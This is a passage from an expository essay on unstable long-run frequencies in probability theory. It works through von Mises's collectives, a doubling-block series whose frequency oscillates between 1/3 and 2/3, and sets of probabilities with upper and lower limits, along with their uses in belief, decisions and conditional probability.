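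Fröhlich and colleagues regard convergence as an idealisation of frequencies that are roughly stable in the data we have, and they think no finite record could refute it. Divergence is likewise an idealisation of frequencies that keep fluctuating, and finite records cannot refute it either. On this view, we should choose whichever idealisation suits the data, and people who always assume convergence will not notice when it is a bad choice.

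This is right about limits, but the dispute over conditions can still be tested. Gorban's seasonal correction shows how. Temperature depends on the time of year, so he removed that influence and examined what remained. A critic could next remove an estimated warming trend. If the corrected temperatures were also steady in years not used to estimate the trend, that would be good evidence that warming had caused the instability. If the critic had to invent a new correction for every decade, we would learn nothing about Moscow's weather from the claim that temperature is stable "under the same conditions".

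Looking for causes is less likely to help when people react to the statistics. The institute also tested half a year of currency prices. If traders discover a regularity in such prices, they will trade on it and may destroy it. Fröhlich and colleagues mention such feedback as one reason deliberate human activity can upset stable frequencies. Even a trader who knew the cause could not hold it fixed, because other traders would respond.

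None of this refutes von Mises's own theory, since he never claimed that every long record is a collective. Khrennikov (2014), in *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)*, quotes von Mises's requirement that there be "sufficient reasons to believe" that the frequency would tend to a limit if the observations continued for ever. Moscow's temperatures may not meet this requirement. But von Mises also treated the settling of frequencies as an observed fact about many mass phenomena, and that claim would be trivial if it covered only the cases in which frequencies settle. It has content because we can often predict which cases those will be. Before tossing a coin another 10,000 times, we can expect the frequency of heads to match that of the last 10,000 tosses more closely than one decade's average temperature matches the next decade's.

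### A series with no limit

We can calculate exactly how the frequency behaves in the series of doubling blocks. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it begins

1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …

After m blocks the series has 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ᵐ − 1 digits. If m is even, the last block consists of 0s, and the number of 1s is

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 2ᵐ⁻² = (2ᵐ − 1)/3,

so the frequency of 1s is exactly 1/3. If m is odd, the last block consists of 1s, and the number of 1s is (2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/3. The frequency is then

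(2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(3(2ᵐ − 1)),

which is slightly more than 2/3 and gets closer to 2/3 as m grows.

| Digits so far | Number of 1s | Frequency of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.669 |
| 255 | 85 | 0.333 |

The frequency never settles, because each new block is longer than all the earlier ones together and can undo their effect. It repeatedly comes as close as we like to every number between 1/3 and 2/3. Adding a digit to a series of n digits changes the frequency by less than 1/n, so late in the series the frequency moves across this range in very small steps.

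Changing conditions do not always keep a frequency from settling. Suppose blocks of 1s still alternated with blocks of 0s, but every block had 1,000 digits. The conditions would change just as completely from block to block, but the frequency of 1s after n digits would be at most 500/n above one half, which is 0.0005 after a million digits. A regular yearly cycle of seasons likewise does not prevent a long-run average from settling. An average keeps moving for ever only if the changes last longer and longer as the record grows. Gorban gives a smoother example, a wave with random noise added, in which each cycle is longer than the last by a fixed factor. So anyone who blames changing conditions for an unstable frequency should also explain why the changes do not average out.

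### Sets of probabilities

If a series has no limiting frequency, von Mises's theory gives it no probabilities. Ivanenko and Labkovsky instead give it all the values to which its frequencies keep returning. In the block series, these are all the probabilities of a 1 from 1/3 to 2/3. They call this set the statistical regularity of the series. Fröhlich and colleagues call the top of the range the upper probability and the bottom the lower probability:

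upper probability = lim sup k/n,
lower probability = lim inf k/n,

where k is the number of 1s in the first n digits. The lim sup is the highest value that the frequency approaches again and again, however far the series continues, and the lim inf is the lowest. Early extremes do not count, so the 0.714 in the table has no effect on the upper probability.

Each probability in the set obeys the usual addition rule, but the upper and lower values do not. In the block series, a 0 also has an upper probability of 2/3, so the upper probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 4/3. This sum exceeds 1 because the two frequencies peak at different times, although they always add up to 1 at any given time.

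Every series has such a set, even a series with no pattern, because frequencies between 0 and 1 must keep coming close to at least one value. If the trials are independent and share a fixed distribution over finitely many outcomes, then with probability one the set contains only that distribution. Ordinary stochastic randomness is the special case in which the set has one member.

Ivanenko and Labkovsky also prove a converse. Every non-empty closed set of probabilities is the statistical regularity of some "sampling net", an arrangement of finite samples that need not be the opening stretches of one continuing series. For example, separate samples of three digits could alternately contain one 1 and two 1s. The frequencies of 1s would then be 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3 and so on, and the set would contain only those two values. A single series could not produce this set, since its running frequency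 has to pass through the values in between.

Fröhlich and colleagues show that a single series is enough if we care only about the upper and lower values. Their theorem covers any finite number of possible outcomes, as well as the long-run averages of payoffs that depend on those outcomes. With two outcomes and limits of 0.2 and 0.5, for example, we can write 1s until the frequency of 1s reaches 0.5, then 0s until it falls to 0.2, and keep alternating.

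Unstable frequencies are connected to a theory of belief that the statistician Peter Walley developed. De Finetti's bettor names one price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. Walley lets the selling price, called the upper price, exceed the buying price, so a cautious person may refuse to trade at any price in between. He still requires the prices to be coherent, so that, for instance, the upper price for two bets together does not exceed the sum of their separate upper prices. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that every coherent system of upper prices matches the highest long-run averages in some series. The mathematics of cautious belief therefore also describes unstable frequencies, although this does not show that a person with such prices believes in any unstable series or that nature contains one.

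These sets also matter for decisions. Suppose an insurer pays £90 for each 1 in the block series. The average claim keeps moving between about £30 and £60 per trial. With a premium of £59 per trial, the insurer's average result would keep returning to a loss, however long the business lasted. With any premium above £60, the average would eventually become a profit and remain one. Ivanenko and Labkovsky therefore recommend comparing decisions by the largest average loss that any probability in the set gives. This is the ordinary expected loss if the set contains one probability, and the loss from the worst outcome if it contains every possible probability.

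Conditional probabilities also extend to processes whose frequencies do not settle. In van Fraassen's example of two coins, each coin's frequency of heads settles at 1/2, but the frequency of double heads keeps moving between 1/6 and 1/3. If we count only the trials in which the second coin lands heads, the first coin's frequency of heads keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that whenever the condition's lower probability is above zero, we can find such bounds by applying the usual rule for conditional probability to each member of the set.

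If we accept sets of probabilities, checking for a stable frequency tests only whether one number is enough to describe the long-run frequency, not whether probability applies at all. We could also compare processes by the gap between their upper and lower probabilities, which is 1/3 for the block series and zero for a fair coin. Vervoort's precision δ works in a similar way, since the frequency of 1s in the block series stays within 0.17 of one half after the first few blocks. But at that precision he would have to call one half the probability, whereas the set also shows that the frequency keeps moving.

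Under the new description, every series has a set of probabilities, so having one is no evidence that a process is random in any sense. The block series is perfectly predictable, yet it could have the same upper and lower probabilities as a series of coin tosses whose chance of heads drifts up and down. To distinguish them, we need something like von Mises's place selections. Fröhlich and colleagues mention that Adrian Papamarcou and Terrence Fine defined an "unstable collective", in which the frequency diverges in the same way under every permitted selection. The frequency could also settle within each selection but at different values, like the defect rates for Mondays and other days at Tutubalin's factory.

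Fröhlich and colleagues admit that their theory has little empirical content without an assumption of this kind, because no finite part of a series determines its upper and lower probabilities. For example, the frequency will keep moving between 1/3 and 2/3 only if the blocks keep doubling, and seeing the first twenty blocks, just over a million digits, doesn't establish that they will. If the blocks stopped growing, the frequency would eventually settle.
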